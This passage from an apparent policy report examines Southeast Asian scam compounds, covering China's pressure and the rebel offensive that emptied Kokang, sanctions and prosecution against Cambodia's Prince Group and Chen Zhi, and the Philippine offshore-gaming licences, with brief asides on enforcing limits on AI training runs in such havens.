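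Phone data like this can place a device near a building, but it can't identify the owner or show what the owner did there. The seven phones could belong to officials collecting bribes, but also to inspectors, contractors or negotiators. A government too weak to close a compound would still need to talk to the people who run it. The locations can be wrong or faked. The data also covers only people whose apps share it, so seven is probably an undercount. A comparison with an ordinary border town would help, because seven phones would mean little if as many travelled between that town and the ministries. Di Girolamo's claim that the compounds make trillions of dollars a year is far above other estimates, which are in the tens of billions. His findings mainly help rebut a claim that the government and the compounds had no contact.

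*Kyar Phyant Scam Continues Their Operations* (2026), a map by the Myanmar research institute ISP-Myanmar, addresses whether the activity returns. Using data up to 12 January 2026, it traces online scam operations ("kyar phyant" is a Burmese term for such scams) from Shwe Kokko, KK Park and other compounds to nearby villages, particularly in areas held by the Karen National Army and the smaller DKBA militia. ISP-Myanmar does not give a total number of relocated sites, but gangs fleeing an honest crackdown would have little reason to resettle on land belonging to a militia that had helped to carry it out. This is better evidence against the militia than against the generals, who may not control those villages.

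### Why the categories blur

Officials in the same state can differ in their willingness and capacity to act. In its *2025 Trafficking in Persons Report*, the US State Department wrote that Cambodia had no explicit policy of trafficking people into scam operations, but that there was a "government pattern" of it. It accused senior officials of obstructing investigations. A detective in the same country may be honest but short of staff. The report's chapter on Laos describes both complicit officials and border officials whose awareness and capacity remained low despite training. Both descriptions can be accurate, so a foreign government that asks whether "Laos" is willing may not get a useful answer. It would do better to ask which office could close a scam site and who could stop that office from acting.

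Officials can also deliberately weaken their state's ability to enforce the law. In 2023 Cambodia's government revoked the licence of Voice of Democracy, a news outlet that had published more than 100 articles about the compounds. If police later said they didn't know where the compounds were, that would be partly true, but only because their own government had silenced the people who were telling them. A state can also limit its own ability to act by leaving a police post unstaffed or giving up its right to enter a zone. Outsiders should therefore look for evidence from before the weakness appeared, and ask whether the state once had the ability and who benefited when it was lost.

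A complicit government has good reason to claim incapacity, because an incapable state may be excused under international law and may receive training and equipment, whereas a complicit one risks sanctions. The claim alone is therefore weak evidence of incapacity. It becomes more convincing when the government accepts conditions that would be awkward for a complicit state, such as allowing foreign investigators on the site or publishing a list of the places it has closed.

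### How much one observation should change a judgement

An observation helps distinguish complicity from incapacity if it is more likely under one than under the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 host states are complicit and 50 are incapable. Someone warns the compound before a raid in 30 of the complicit states and in 10 of the incapable ones, where a junior officer might sell the information. Of the 40 states where a warning occurred, 30 are complicit, so an outsider who thought there was a 50 per cent chance of complicity should raise that to 75 per cent after learning of a warning.

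The estimate depends on how common complicity is to begin with. If only 20 of the 100 states were complicit, the same rates would produce 12 warnings in complicit states and 16 in incapable ones, so a warning would imply a 43 per cent chance of complicity. If complicit and incapable states were equally likely to exaggerate a demolition, an exaggerated demolition should not change the estimate. Ten warnings from the same corrupt officer should count for little more than one. The example leaves out capture, which would probably produce more warnings than either complicity or incapacity.

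### The cost of being wrong

Punishing a weak state takes money from a government that already has too little, and may leave it more dependent on the militia or tycoon it should be confronting. Ordinary people also suffer, as they did when Thailand cut off power and fuel to Myanmar's border towns. Officials who wanted to cooperate have less reason to try again.

Financing a complicit state can give money and equipment to the people who protect the criminals. Sharing intelligence with it can be worse, because officials can use a list of targets to warn the people on it. People held by the criminals may be hurt as a result. One survivor told Amnesty that his manager broke a beer bottle over his head and said it was for sending his location to the police.

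How sure an outsider needs to be that a state is complicit depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If punishing a weak state and financing a complicit one were equally harmful, a 75 per cent chance of complicity would be enough to justify punishment. If punishing a weak state were four times as harmful, 75 per cent would not be enough. Punishment would have a 25 per cent chance of causing four units of harm, an average of 1, while financing would have a 75 per cent chance of causing one unit, an average of 0.75. The outsider would need to be more than 80 per cent sure before punishment became the better choice.

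Most of this evidence takes months to collect, but a prohibited training run on a thousand chips could finish in twelve days, so foreign governments would have to judge the host state mainly by how it has handled other crimes. That record could mislead them, because police who take money from casinos may have no reason to protect a warehouse full of chips until its owners pay them too.

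## How did China get the Kokang scam enclaves closed?

Until early 2024 Myanmar had another large cluster of scam compounds in Kokang, a mountainous district on its northern border with China. The Kokang people are ethnic Chinese and speak Chinese. USIP estimated that in 2023 more than 100 compounds there held 20,000 to 30,000 people in an area about the size of Rhode Island. China spent months asking Myanmar's army to close them, with little result. Then a rebel army captured Kokang in ten weeks, and the compounds emptied.

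### The four families

The rebels, the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army (MNDAA), grew out of a communist mutiny in 1989 and held Kokang until 2009. That year Min Aung Hlaing, the general who later led the 2021 coup, directed an operation that drove them out. Bai Suocheng defected from the MNDAA to the army's side, and his men became a border guard force. Like the Karen militia near Thailand, this force was partly under army command but mostly ran its own affairs. According to Firstpost, four families, the Ming, Bai, Wei and Liu, came to dominate Laukkai, the district's capital.

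The families also held public office. Ming Xuechang had been a member of parliament for the army's political party. Wei Chaoren sat in the national parliament while his younger brother held military power, and the family drew government salaries for guarding the border, according to Global Times' *Documentary exposes Wei family’s northern Myanmar telecom fraud crimes* (2026). The Liu family's company, Fully Light, had more than 30 subsidiaries in businesses from jade mines to casinos. The border guard force ran some scam compounds itself and took a share of the profits from others.

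Myanmar's army had created this militia, and it armed and paid the Wei family's units, according to Chinese state media reports that Radio Free Asia's Burmese service summarised. That points to complicity. But Crisis Group's *Scam Centres and Ceasefires* (2024) notes that the central government had never controlled Kokang directly. To close the compounds, the army would have had to confront the only force holding the district for it.

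### From requests to war

In May 2023 China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, met Min Aung Hlaing and urged him to do more about the scam centres. Chinese officials also met representatives of the four families three times but achieved little, according to Global Times' *10-minute operation highlights China's decisive crackdown on northern Myanmar telecom fraud* (2026). In August gunmen shot at more than 20 Chinese nationals fleeing a compound, killing six. The Global Times article previewed a documentary that China's police ministry co-produced, in which Bai Suocheng's son, Bai Yingcang, said the families realised only in September that China was serious.

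China got quicker results from two neighbouring border areas, Wa and Mong La, which have their own armies. Both use Chinese currency, electricity and telephone networks, and many of their leaders carry Chinese identity cards. In mid-September their authorities expelled 1,207 people to China. China later issued warrants for two senior Wa officials and detained the deputy commander of the Wa army during a visit. The Wa responded by raiding more than 40 compounds and handing over 4,000 people, along with tens of thousands of phones and computers.

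Kokang resisted China's pressure. Around the start of October, China invited prominent Kokang figures to a trade fair across the border and arrested 11 of them, including the head of Fully Light. By the middle of the month, Kokang had released only 377 people.

On 20 October, guards at Crouching Tiger Villa, a Ming family compound, fired on workers who were trying to escape and killed a number of Chinese citizens. Four of the dead were allegedly undercover Chinese police. Crisis Group cites a social media post by Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run Global Times, for that claim, so it remains uncertain.

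A week later, on 27 October, the MNDAA and two allied rebel armies attacked army positions across northern Shan State, the region that includes Kokang. They called themselves the Three Brotherhood Alliance and named the offensive Operation 1027 after its date. In their opening statement, they promised to fight online fraud along the Chinese border and overthrow the military government. They soon overran more than 100 army outposts.

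China now used arrest warrants to pressure Myanmar's army. On 12 November it issued warrants for Ming Xuechang and three of his relatives. The army immediately sent a large force to find them and handed over the three relatives within four days. Ming died during the arrest. State media called it suicide, while the MNDAA said the army had executed him.

On 10 December, just after the first round of ceasefire talks in the Chinese city of Kunming, Chinese police issued warrants for ten more people, including Bai Suocheng. USIP explained that the army could not hold Kokang without these leaders, so handing them over would mean giving up the district. But refusing would provoke China, and the rebels might catch the men first and hand them over instead.

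The army left its last base in Laukkai on 4 January 2024, under a deal that let almost 2,400 soldiers and family members withdraw. A week later China brokered a ceasefire. On 30 January Myanmar handed ten suspects, including Bai Suocheng, to Chinese police at the airport in Naypyidaw. Four other leaders on China's list were not among them, according to BNI's *Junta Hands Over Some Kokang Telecom Scam Leaders with Chinese Warrants*.

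### Trials and executions

Army, militia and rebel authorities across Myanmar handed over 41,000 suspects to China during 2023. The total since then has passed 59,000 Chinese nationals, according to Deng (2026), *Major three-part documentary chronicles China's efforts on combating Myanmar telecom fraud*, in Global Times. Both figures include people from outside Kokang. Crisis Group wrote that the vast majority of those returned in 2023 were low-level scammers or trafficking victims the gangs had forced to work. By the end of 2025 Chinese courts had sentenced more than 41,000 returned suspects, probably including some of those victims.

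| Family | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Ming | 11 people executed on 29 January 2026 |
| Bai | Four people executed in February 2026, including Bai Yingcang; Bai Suocheng died of illness after receiving a death sentence |
| Wei | Three death sentences, three life sentences and 55 shorter terms on 13 October 2026, in first-instance verdicts |
| Liu | Case still under way in May 2026 |

The 11 people in the Ming case were sentenced in September 2025 and lost their appeals that November. China's Supreme People's Court then approved the executions (Cao, *11 Myanmar syndicate members executed*, 2026). The court found that the Ming group and its partners had carried out fraud involving 10 billion yuan since 2015, and blamed them for killing or seriously injuring 14 Chinese citizens (JURIST, *China executes 11 gang members linked to Myanmar scam compounds*, 2026). In the Wei case, the courts put the gambling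 and fraud at 12.2 billion yuan, about $1.8 billion (Xinhua, *China sentences 3 from northern Myanmar telecom fraud ring to death*, 2026).

Some of the defendants were foreigners who had committed their crimes abroad. China's criminal law covers them if the victims were Chinese, the offence carries at least three years in prison, and the act was also punishable where it took place. This legal basis is fairly ordinary, but Ford, writing for the German broadcaster DW, calls the Chinese justice system opaque. Outsiders can do little to check the courts' findings. State television broadcast an interview that Bai Yingcang gave before his execution.

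### Did China approve the offensive?

Accounts differ on whether China merely tolerated Operation 1027, the rebel offensive, or actively helped it. ISP-Myanmar's *Managing the Margins* says only that China did not oppose it. In March 2024 Crisis Group wrote of "tacit support". Its 2025 briefing, *Fractured Heartland*, says that China "greenlighted" the offensive but expected the MNDAA to stop once it had retaken Kokang. Global Initiative's *China’s acquiescence to Myanmar’s military regime fuels foreigner butchering scam epidemic* goes furthest, saying that China intervened by supporting the offensive and that Chinese police were already gathering evidence against the Bai family as rebel forces made their final push.

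China almost certainly knew about the offensive beforehand. It has had ties to the MNDAA's leaders since the 1970s, and the rebels were reportedly planning the attack months ahead. China also had the means to object. It usually tries hard to prevent fighting on this border, because the MNDAA's failed attempt to retake Kokang in 2015 drove tens of thousands of refugees into China. This time Chinese diplomats mostly told Myanmar's army to show restraint and hand over suspects. They brought the two sides together only after the rebels had taken most of Kokang. The Diplomat (2023) reports that spokespeople for the alliance told the BBC that China had not directly asked them to stop.

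The case that China approved the offensive is weaker. Chinese officials had urged the rebel armies to show restraint for much of 2023 and brokered peace talks with them in June, according to ABC 17 News' *How online scam warlords have made China start to lose patience*. The MNDAA had wanted its territory back since 2009, so it needed no encouragement to attack. Its public promise to fight scams looks like an attempt to win China over, which would have been less necessary if China had already agreed.

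The stronger wording in later accounts does not seem to come from new evidence. Where *Fractured Heartland* says "greenlighted", it cites Crisis Group's own 2024 briefing, which relied heavily on interviews with Chinese academics close to the government. In spring 2024 USIP wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that China knew about the offensive and supported it, but did not present that evidence. Most likely, China knew, signalled to the rebels that it would not try to stop them, and then used their victories. None of these accounts documents a Chinese order for this offensive or a delivery of Chinese weapons for it.

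China's legal position depends on whether it armed the rebels or only declined to restrain them. If it only declined to restrain them, it is hard to name a rule that it broke, since they were fighting in their own country. Even open approval would not make their attacks China's own acts under the effective control test. But arming and training rebels in another country is unlawful, as American support for the contras was. Crisis Group says that China has long supplied weapons, directly or indirectly, to groups along this border to deter Myanmar's army from attacking them. If some of those weapons reached the MNDAA, China's legal position is worse than its quiet role in 2023 would suggest.

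### Why the pressure worked

China had four advantages in Kokang that few other states have in dealing with a haven.

| Advantage | China and Kokang | Thailand and Myawaddy | United States and Russian ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared land border | Yes | Yes | No |
| Control of trade and power | Strong | Partial, since compounds can run on generators | Little |
| Victims and suspects of its own nationality | Many of both | Some | Victims only, for the most part |
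| Armed rival able to take the ground | The MNDAA | The Karen National Union, which holds neither Shwe Kokko nor KK Park | None |

The suspects' nationality made a practical difference. Kokang's elite did business in China, so Chinese police could arrest some of them by inviting them there. Returned workers could testify in their own language, and Chinese victims gave the government a reason to make the scams a priority. American police have none of these advantages when pursuing a Russian hacker who stays in Russia.

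A comparison with the Wa suggests that China succeeded when those protecting the scam enclaves depended on it. The Wa leaders did, and they gave way within weeks, without a war. Kokang's families also lived beside China, but Myanmar's army backed them, and five months of requests and arrests freed only a few hundred people. After 27 October, the army was losing and needed China to restrain the rebels, so it could not easily ignore an arrest warrant. Arrests alone have done less elsewhere. Thailand detained She Zhijiang, the businessman behind Shwe Kokko's main complex, in August 2022 and extradited him to China in November 2025, but the complex kept growing in the meantime.

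China lacks some of these advantages in Cambodia, which does not border China and has no rebel army that could take Sihanoukville. Even in Kokang, eight months passed between Qin's visit and the fall of Laukkai, too long for a government trying to stop a twelve-day training run.

### What it cost

More than 50,000 people who had fled to Wa territory to escape the fighting returned to Kokang after the January ceasefire. Airstrikes near Laukkai in late December killed civilians, some of them Chinese, and a stray shell later injured several people inside China. The war also disrupted border trade worth nearly $4 billion a year.

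In 2024 the rebels advanced beyond Kokang into towns where most people are ethnic Shan. In the middle of that year they captured Lashio, the largest town in northern Shan State, along with the army's regional headquarters. Residents of the areas they took have described arbitrary taxes, forced recruitment and abusive administration. China now feared that the military government would collapse, and turned against the forces it had tolerated. It froze assets linked to the Wa army, a main source of the rebels' weapons, and demanded that the Wa army stop supplying them. In April 2025 the MNDAA handed Lashio back to the army under a deal that China brokered and observed. In October a second member of the alliance, the Ta'ang National Liberation Army, agreed to give up two more towns in exchange for a ceasefire. By then the two former allies had also clashed over the town of Kutkai, as ACLED's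 *Recent territorial clashes within Myanmar’s Brotherhood Alliance signal shift toward Beijing* describes.

Much of the scam industry survived by moving. USIP reported that hundreds of syndicate leaders fled Kokang for Karen State and elsewhere, and helped the DKBA militia build Taichang Park, a new group of compounds near Myawaddy. Naw Betty Han found that the gangs moving south in 2024 were switching to English-speaking targets to avoid angering China. USIP had also reported that the Liu family's company had gambling operations in Sihanoukville. That made Cambodia an obvious refuge, but it doesn't prove that Kokang's compounds moved there.

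Some scammers stayed close to China. By early 2024 fraud gangs had occupied a high-rise in Muse, another Myanmar border town, less than 200 metres from a Chinese border post. Scams also returned to Mong La after the earlier crackdown there. In July 2024 a gang in that area impersonated a company chairman and tricked an accountant in eastern China into transferring 17 million yuan.

Chinese police report that telecom fraud cases fell by 15.6 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. If the figures are right, people in China have benefited. But the run of monthly declines that officials cite began in October 2025, almost two years after Laukkai fell, so other measures may have contributed more than closing the enclaves did. The closures may have left the rest of the world worse off, because gangs that had mostly robbed Chinese people began targeting people elsewhere.

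### Can a third party's war be a legitimate response?

Most of what China did openly would be easy to defend. It asked the host government to act, gave it several months, charged named suspects and arrested those who entered China, all without using force in Myanmar. The executions can be criticized on other grounds, but they don't affect whether China could lawfully pursue the suspects. China's own record weakens its position, because most of the gang leaders were Chinese and, USIP says, corrupt Chinese officials had helped them for more than a decade before Beijing took the problem seriously.

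The war is much harder to justify. Crisis Group thinks the MNDAA's offensive was not feasible without China's acquiescence. If so, China shares some responsibility for what followed, including the flight of people who had no say in whether their district should become a battlefield to stop online fraud. One defence is that the MNDAA would have attacked anyway, and that China had no duty to protect a military government which had itself seized power by force. Restraining the rebels would also have been interference, as it was when China later pushed them out of Lashio. But this defence holds only if China's attitude made no difference to whether the MNDAA attacked.

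Working through the rebels also left nobody answerable for how the war was fought. A state that sends its own troops has to explain its aims and can order the troops to halt. China never admitted to backing the offensive and could not keep it within Kokang. It did not get Lashio returned to the junta until April 2025, and it had to coerce the same armies to do so. The Kokang campaign shows that a war can close a haven, but it is a poor precedent for a response that other states are expected to accept as legitimate.

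China didn't have to settle whether Myanmar's army was unwilling or unable to act. The warrants and battlefield losses made the army more willing, and the MNDAA supplied the force to take the ground. Using a rival army is attractive partly because it can remove a host whether the host is complicit or incapable. This is also a reason to be suspicious of the method, since a weak government that had sincerely tried to close the compounds could have lost its territory just as easily.

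## What have sanctions and prosecution done to Cambodia's Prince Group?

China was able to arrest some of Kokang's elite by inviting them to a trade fair. The United States had no such leverage over the people behind Cambodia's scam compounds and has no extradition treaty with Cambodia. But some of the richest kept their wealth abroad, where other governments could reach it. In October 2025 American and British authorities targeted the wealth of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, and its founder, Chen Zhi. Twelve weeks later Cambodia arrested him and sent him to China.

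### The company and its founder

Chen comes from Fujian, in southeastern China. According to Caixin's *Six Things to Know About the Fall of Cambodia’s Cybercrime Kingpin* (2026), he managed an internet cafe and then made his first fortune from unauthorised servers for a Korean video game. Chinese police broke up that business in 2011 without charging him. By then he was investing in land in Sihanoukville. Over the next decade Prince Group built shopping malls and apartment blocks, won a banking licence and started an airline.

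A rich foreigner could openly buy much of his standing in Cambodia. Chen got citizenship in 2014, which required investing more than $250,000, and a royal title in 2020, which required donating $500,000, according to The Record's *Alleged cyber scam kingpin arrested, extradited to China*. In the same year he became an adviser to Prime Minister Hun Sen with the rank of minister. Global Initiative (2026) reported that he had by then given the government more than $18 million. He later advised Hun Sen's son and successor, Hun Manet. According to Caixin, Sar Sokha, who later became interior minister, left Prince's casino company, Jin Bei Group, in August 2018, though nobody has proved that Sar Sokha did anything wrong.

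American prosecutors say these businesses were a front. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*, they accuse Chen of conspiring to commit wire fraud and launder money. He faces up to 40 years in prison if convicted. They allege that he kept ledgers showing which fraud ran from which room, and that he discussed beating workers who "caused trouble", once adding that they should not be "beaten to death". He and his executives allegedly bribed officials and used political influence in several countries to keep the police away.

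The size of the operation is uncertain. Prosecutors claim the scams once earned up to $30 million a day. A year at that rate would bring in $11 billion, nearly as much as USIP's estimate for all of Cambodia, so the peak was probably short or one of the figures is wrong. Investigators have tied far smaller losses to particular victims. In one money-laundering case from 2022, the FBI identified 259 Americans who had lost a total of $18 million to scammers at Jin Bei. Greig (2026), in *US issues more sanctions against Prince Group scam center affiliates*, writes of hundreds of compounds, but the Treasury counted at least ten, and prosecutors applied "hundreds" to the trafficked workers.

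Chen allegedly made money from other people's scams too. Zhao Hui, a Cambodian whom the United States sanctioned on 19 November 2026, leased a compound from Prince and paid Chen protection fees, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions Cambodian Scam Center Operator and Burma Militia Commanders* (2026). If so, Chen both developed and protected that compound, whereas the Karen militia at Shwe Kokko needs a partner to fill both roles.

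In November 2025 Prince Group said that it "categorically rejects" the accusations and called the seizures of its assets unlawful. No American jury has heard the evidence against Chen, because he has never been in American custody.

### From sanctions to arrest

| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | United States and Britain | American charges against Chen and a claim to about $15 billion in bitcoin; joint sanctions, with 146 targets on the American side |
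| December 2025 | Cambodia | Royal decree ending Chen's citizenship |
| 6 January 2026 | Cambodia and China | Arrest of Chen and transfer to China |
| 14 May 2026 | Hong Kong | Court freeze of about HK$9 billion ($1.15 billion) |
| 23 June 2026 | United States | Sanctions on 35 people and companies |
| October 2026 | Cambodia | Announcement that courts had frozen nearly $1 billion in assets |
| 5 November 2026 | United States | Sanctions on 45 more people and companies |

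Cambodia's government was defensive at first. But Singapore, Thailand, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea soon moved against Chen's assets as well, and depositors rushed to withdraw from Prince Bank. The decree in December allowed Cambodia to hand Chen over as a foreigner. After his arrest, Prince Bank went into liquidation and Cambodia's property regulator suspended sales of the group's housing.

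Chen's case in China has moved slowly and mostly out of public view. The authorities formally arrested him only on 6 July, six months after his transfer, according to *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* (Zhang, 2026). Prosecutors dropped a charge of concealing criminal proceeds and added copyright infringement and intentional injury, which carries the death penalty in the worst cases. Zhang (2026) reported in June, in *Top operative of China-born tycoon Chen Zhi extradited from Cambodia*, that Cambodia had also sent China one of Chen's associates, Liu Ren, whom Chinese police accuse of founding a group that ran online gambling platforms.

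### How sanctions cut off dollars

Americans may not do business with anyone on the sanctions list published by the U.S. Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), and they must freeze any property they hold for a listed person. A bank in Phnom Penh does not have to follow this rule at home, but it generally needs an account at an American bank to send dollars abroad, and the American bank must stop any payment involving a listed person. Cambodians do much of their everyday business in dollars, so losing access to them would seriously harm a Cambodian bank.

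The rule also covers companies that OFAC has not named, if listed people together own at least half. If one listed person owns 30 per cent of a company and another owns 20 per cent, the company's American assets are frozen too. OFAC listed Prince Bank by name, but the rule would have covered it anyway, because its two shareholders, Chen and his associate Guy Chhay, were both listed. OFAC's *General License No. 1* gave the bank's partners until 13 November 2025 to wind up their dealings with it, and let them pay it only through frozen accounts.

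The Treasury has a separate power to cut off foreign financial firms that launder money. It used this power against Huione Group, the Cambodian conglomerate behind the online marketplace Huione Guarantee. U.S. Treasury's *U.S. and U.K. Take Largest Action Ever Targeting Cybercriminal Networks* reports that Huione laundered at least $4 billion in about three and a half years. American banks may not hold accounts for Huione and must take reasonable steps to keep it from using another foreign bank's account. In June 2026 the Treasury proposed extending the ban to a company called H-Pay Service and to any successor, since the ban would have little effect if the business could continue under another name.

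### Property and passports

A freeze prevents owners from selling their property, but confiscating it normally requires a further court decision. The British measures covered a £100 million office building and a £12 million mansion in London. The Hong Kong order applied to Chen, 41 associates and several companies, according to Caixin's *Crackdown Widens on Prince Group's Sprawling Cybercrime Network* (2026).

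Cambodia's own freeze could hurt the scam business more than any of these, because it covers buildings inside the haven. It includes casinos and thousands of properties, said Chhay Sinarith, head of the secretariat of the government's anti-scam commission, according to The Straits Times' *Anti-scam action sees US$1b in Cambodia’s Prince Group assets frozen* (2026). Courts have also frozen more than $300 million in bank accounts. Officials are considering whether the state should run the properties temporarily or keep them. If the state keeps them, the government will profit from Chen's downfall after taking his donations for years, and the victims may get nothing.

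American sanctions also normally bar the people listed from entering the United States, and several Asian governments imposed travel bans of their own. Prince's executives had prepared for such bans. Qiu Yong, whom the United States sanctioned in November 2026, holds passports from Cambodia, St Lucia and Türkiye. Hu Xiaowei, reportedly the group's second-in-command, used four identities, and the first American list included only one of them. The United States added the other three in June 2026. Japanese police had recently arrested him in Osaka, according to *US Slaps New Round of Sanctions on Cambodia's Prince Group* (Young, Davies and Yan, 2026).

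### How the executives tried to keep their money

In October 2025, the United States sanctioned Prince's main companies and 117 affiliated businesses, most of them offshore shell companies with no apparent commercial activity. By November 2026, the Treasury had described layers of holding companies, hired directors and corporate service firms that let senior executives control assets without appearing to own them.

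The first round of sanctions named at least six companies that Chen Bo, a Prince director, helped to run, but it did not name him. He had eight months to act before the Treasury listed him personally in June 2026 (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans*). During that time his wife became the owner of his Tokyo mansion. An associate, Visal Pang, held other assets for him. In November the United States sanctioned his wife, Pang and eleven companies that Chen Bo still controlled, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 46 Targets Tied to Prince Group Scam Network* (2026). If he owned at least half of those companies, their American assets had been frozen by law since June, but a bank can apply that rule only if it knows who the owner is.

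The three rounds cover 226 names, counting Hu at least twice. Nobody has published an estimate of how much money escaped being frozen. The list of transfers shows that the sanctions affected the executives, who probably would not otherwise have given away property such as a mansion. It also suggests that the United States and its partners would have frozen more if they had named the executives and their relatives on the first day.

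### Who took the bitcoin?

The largest and most disputed asset is bitcoin. Anyone who knows a bitcoin's private key, a long secret number, can spend the coin. Prosecutors say Chen personally held the keys to 127,271 bitcoin, in wallets that no exchange managed. They also say the US government now has the coins, but the announcement does not explain how it got them. No company could have handed them over on request, so someone must have obtained the keys.

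In November 2025, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, a state body, alleged that American state hackers had stolen the coins in December 2020 from LuBian, a bitcoin mining business connected to Prince. LuBian's software had generated keys that were too easy to guess. The stolen coins barely moved for more than three years, which the Chinese investigators thought was unlike the behavior of ordinary criminals.

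That evidence fits other explanations. A private thief might have been afraid to spend such well-known coins, and American agents could have seized them from the thief later or got the keys from an informant. The Chinese government also has an interest in the dispute, because it is prosecuting Chen and many of his alleged victims were Chinese. Still, the American prosecutors' silence makes the accusation hard to rule out.

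In October 2025 the United States had possession of the bitcoin but was still asking a court for ownership, though Greig and Global Initiative both write that it confiscated the coins. If American hackers did take them in 2020, the government seized property abroad almost five years before it publicly asked a judge for ownership. Other states would find that much harder to accept than a freeze on a house in London, even if Chen is guilty of everything prosecutors allege.

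### What changed for other tycoons

Before it sanctioned Chen, the US Treasury had sanctioned another Cambodian tycoon, Ly Yong Phat, and his conglomerate, L.Y.P. Group, in September 2024. It did so without an accompanying indictment or forfeiture claim. A year later, the State Department complained that Cambodia had not prosecuted a senator from the ruling party, a description that fits Ly.

Kok An is another senator and an ally of Hun Sen. The United States sanctioned him and 28 other people and entities in April 2026, according to Reuters' *US imposes sanctions on Cambodian senator and 28 others* (2026). U.S. Treasury officials say scam centres operate on properties he owns around the country, and that he used his political connections to protect them. He was still in the senate more than three months after Chen's arrest, when Cambodia's crackdown was supposedly at its height.

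Cambodia arrested the casino owner Ly Kuong ten days after Chen, which shows that a local tycoon can also lose his protection. But Chen was easier to give up than Ly Yong Phat or Kok An. China wanted him, and the government could cancel the citizenship it had sold him. He also faced a forfeiture claim and seizures in half a dozen places, which made him harder to protect. There are too few cases to tell which of these mattered most, but Ly Yong Phat's record suggests that an American sanctions listing alone does little harm to a man with a seat in the ruling party.

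### Did the pressure change Cambodia?

Outside pressure may have moved a complicit state to arrest Chen. The timing supports this reading, since Beijing police had set up a task force on him in 2020, yet he kept his business and his titles for five more years, then lost them within three months of the American and British action. Cambodia also had other reasons to want foreign support, because it was in a border conflict with Thailand, whose air force had bombed several scam compounds.

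The Western measures may have worked mainly by prompting China to act. Global Initiative argues that Beijing did so because other countries might otherwise have seized the rest of Chen's assets and even put him on trial. A trial abroad could have revealed how he had avoided Chinese police for so long. American prosecutors allege that he bought influence in China as well as in Cambodia.

Jacob Sims, an expert on transnational crime at Harvard University's Asia Center, told The Record that Chen's arrest was "the best among bad options" for Cambodia and not a sign of reform. Sending Chen to China also meant that evidence of "broader elite complicity" would not come out in an American courtroom.

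Sims is probably right about the effect. American prosecutors would have had to support their bribery allegations in public, while the Chinese charges reported in the press do not include bribery. The motive is less clear. The Cambodian government might have sent Chen to China even if it had nothing to hide, because China has an extradition treaty with Cambodia, had investigated him first, and asked for him.

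By October 2026 Cambodian courts had issued warrants for 32 people in the Prince case, and the government was asking Interpol to help find 29 who had fled abroad. Chhay Sinarith named six alleged ringleaders whom police had arrested. They included Chen and Eng Dara, who may be the Ing Dara whom the United States sanctioned as a director of Prince companies. Chhay Sinarith did not identify any of the six as a public official. In January Global Initiative had found that none of the politicians and officials who took Prince's donations or worked openly with it had faced justice, and the October announcement did not indicate that this had changed.

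It can be true both that foreign governments made protecting Chen too damaging for Cambodia and that Cambodia gave him up while sparing the people who had protected him. His arrest is strong evidence against incapacity, because a state that can detain one of its best-connected businessmen and put him on a plane the same day could have investigated him years earlier. The arrest also fits capture better than a single policy of complicity, since the outcome seems to have depended on each tycoon's connections. The United States and Britain could act without settling which explanation was right, because they froze property within their own reach and left Cambodia to decide whether to keep protecting Chen.

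### What is still operating

Prince has largely stopped functioning, and its compounds began to empty in January. Thousands of workers walked out after their bosses fled, but Cambodian police were largely absent, and some Prince-linked compounds reportedly moved workers and equipment to new sites. On 16 May, police raided two buildings at Prince Plaza in central Phnom Penh. They detained 104 people on suspicion of directing telecom fraud and another 21 on suspicion of holding people illegally. If the suspicions are right, scammers were still working in a Prince building more than four months after Chen's arrest.

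The government says it investigated 910 places between July 2025 and September 2026, including all 86 "major scam centres" it had identified. Amnesty had found signs of intervention at only 24 of the 86 compounds on its own list. If the two lists are the same, officials have now at least looked into every site on it. The published figures don't include how many of the government's 86 centres are still running. Over the same period, courts ordered 5,778 people detained, and Cambodia sent home 22,892 foreigners.

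Some scammers left before the police reached them. American prosecutors say Chui Kok Wa, a Malaysian, fled Cambodia's crackdown and started again in Madagascar in the summer of 2026. He allegedly stole $516,695 from 74 cryptocurrency wallets before the authorities broke up the operation later that year. The sum is tiny compared with Prince's alleged income, but he needed only a few months to set up the operation, on another continent and without Chen's political connections.

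## What happened when the Philippines banned offshore gaming operators?

Cambodia handed over Chen Zhi only after foreign governments had targeted his fortune. The Philippines also had scam compounds, many posing as legal online casinos, and has used its own police and courts to close most of the large ones.

### A licence to serve gamblers abroad

Philippine Offshore Gaming Operators, or POGOs, took bets over the internet on sport, computer-generated games of chance and live-streamed casino tables. They were allowed to accept only customers outside the country. The Inquirer's *One year after ban, Pogo's shadow still looms in the Philippines* (2025) dates the business to 2003, when it was unregulated. In August 2016, early in Rodrigo Duterte's presidency, the state gaming corporation, PAGCOR, issued rules for it. PAGCOR also runs its own casinos, so it both regulated the gambling business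 and competed in it.

A foreign company could get a licence if it appointed a local agent. Its site could not be in a residential area or have more than 25,000 square metres of floor space, according to PwC's *POGOs*. Other firms supplied the licensees with software, studios and technical support.

A licence was useful to fraudsters because it gave them a lawful explanation for the things that scam compounds and online casinos both need: hundreds of foreign workers, a large guarded building, and a steady flow of money from abroad. Risa Hontiveros, the senator who led the main inquiry into the industry, said PAGCOR had approved operations that became scam hubs. She also blamed a visa-on-arrival scheme under Duterte, which led to a bribery scandal at the immigration bureau and let in POGO workers, including fugitives, without proper checks.

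The state earned fees and taxes in return. Focus Gaming News gives PAGCOR's own figures for the fees:

| Year | Licensees | PAGCOR's collections, in pesos | Average per licensee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 298 | 7.96 billion | 27 million |
| 2022 | 158 | 2.99 billion | 19 million |
| 2023 | 87 | 5.1 billion | 59 million |

The 2023 total was worth about $92 million. The Philippine Information Agency's *PAGCOR 2023 revenues up 35% to P79.4 billion* (2024) puts that year's income from offshore gaming at 3.15 billion pesos, so the higher total may include other charges. GMA News reported that POGOs also paid 8.88 billion pesos in taxes in 2022, more than twice as much as in 2021.

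### Bamban and its mayor

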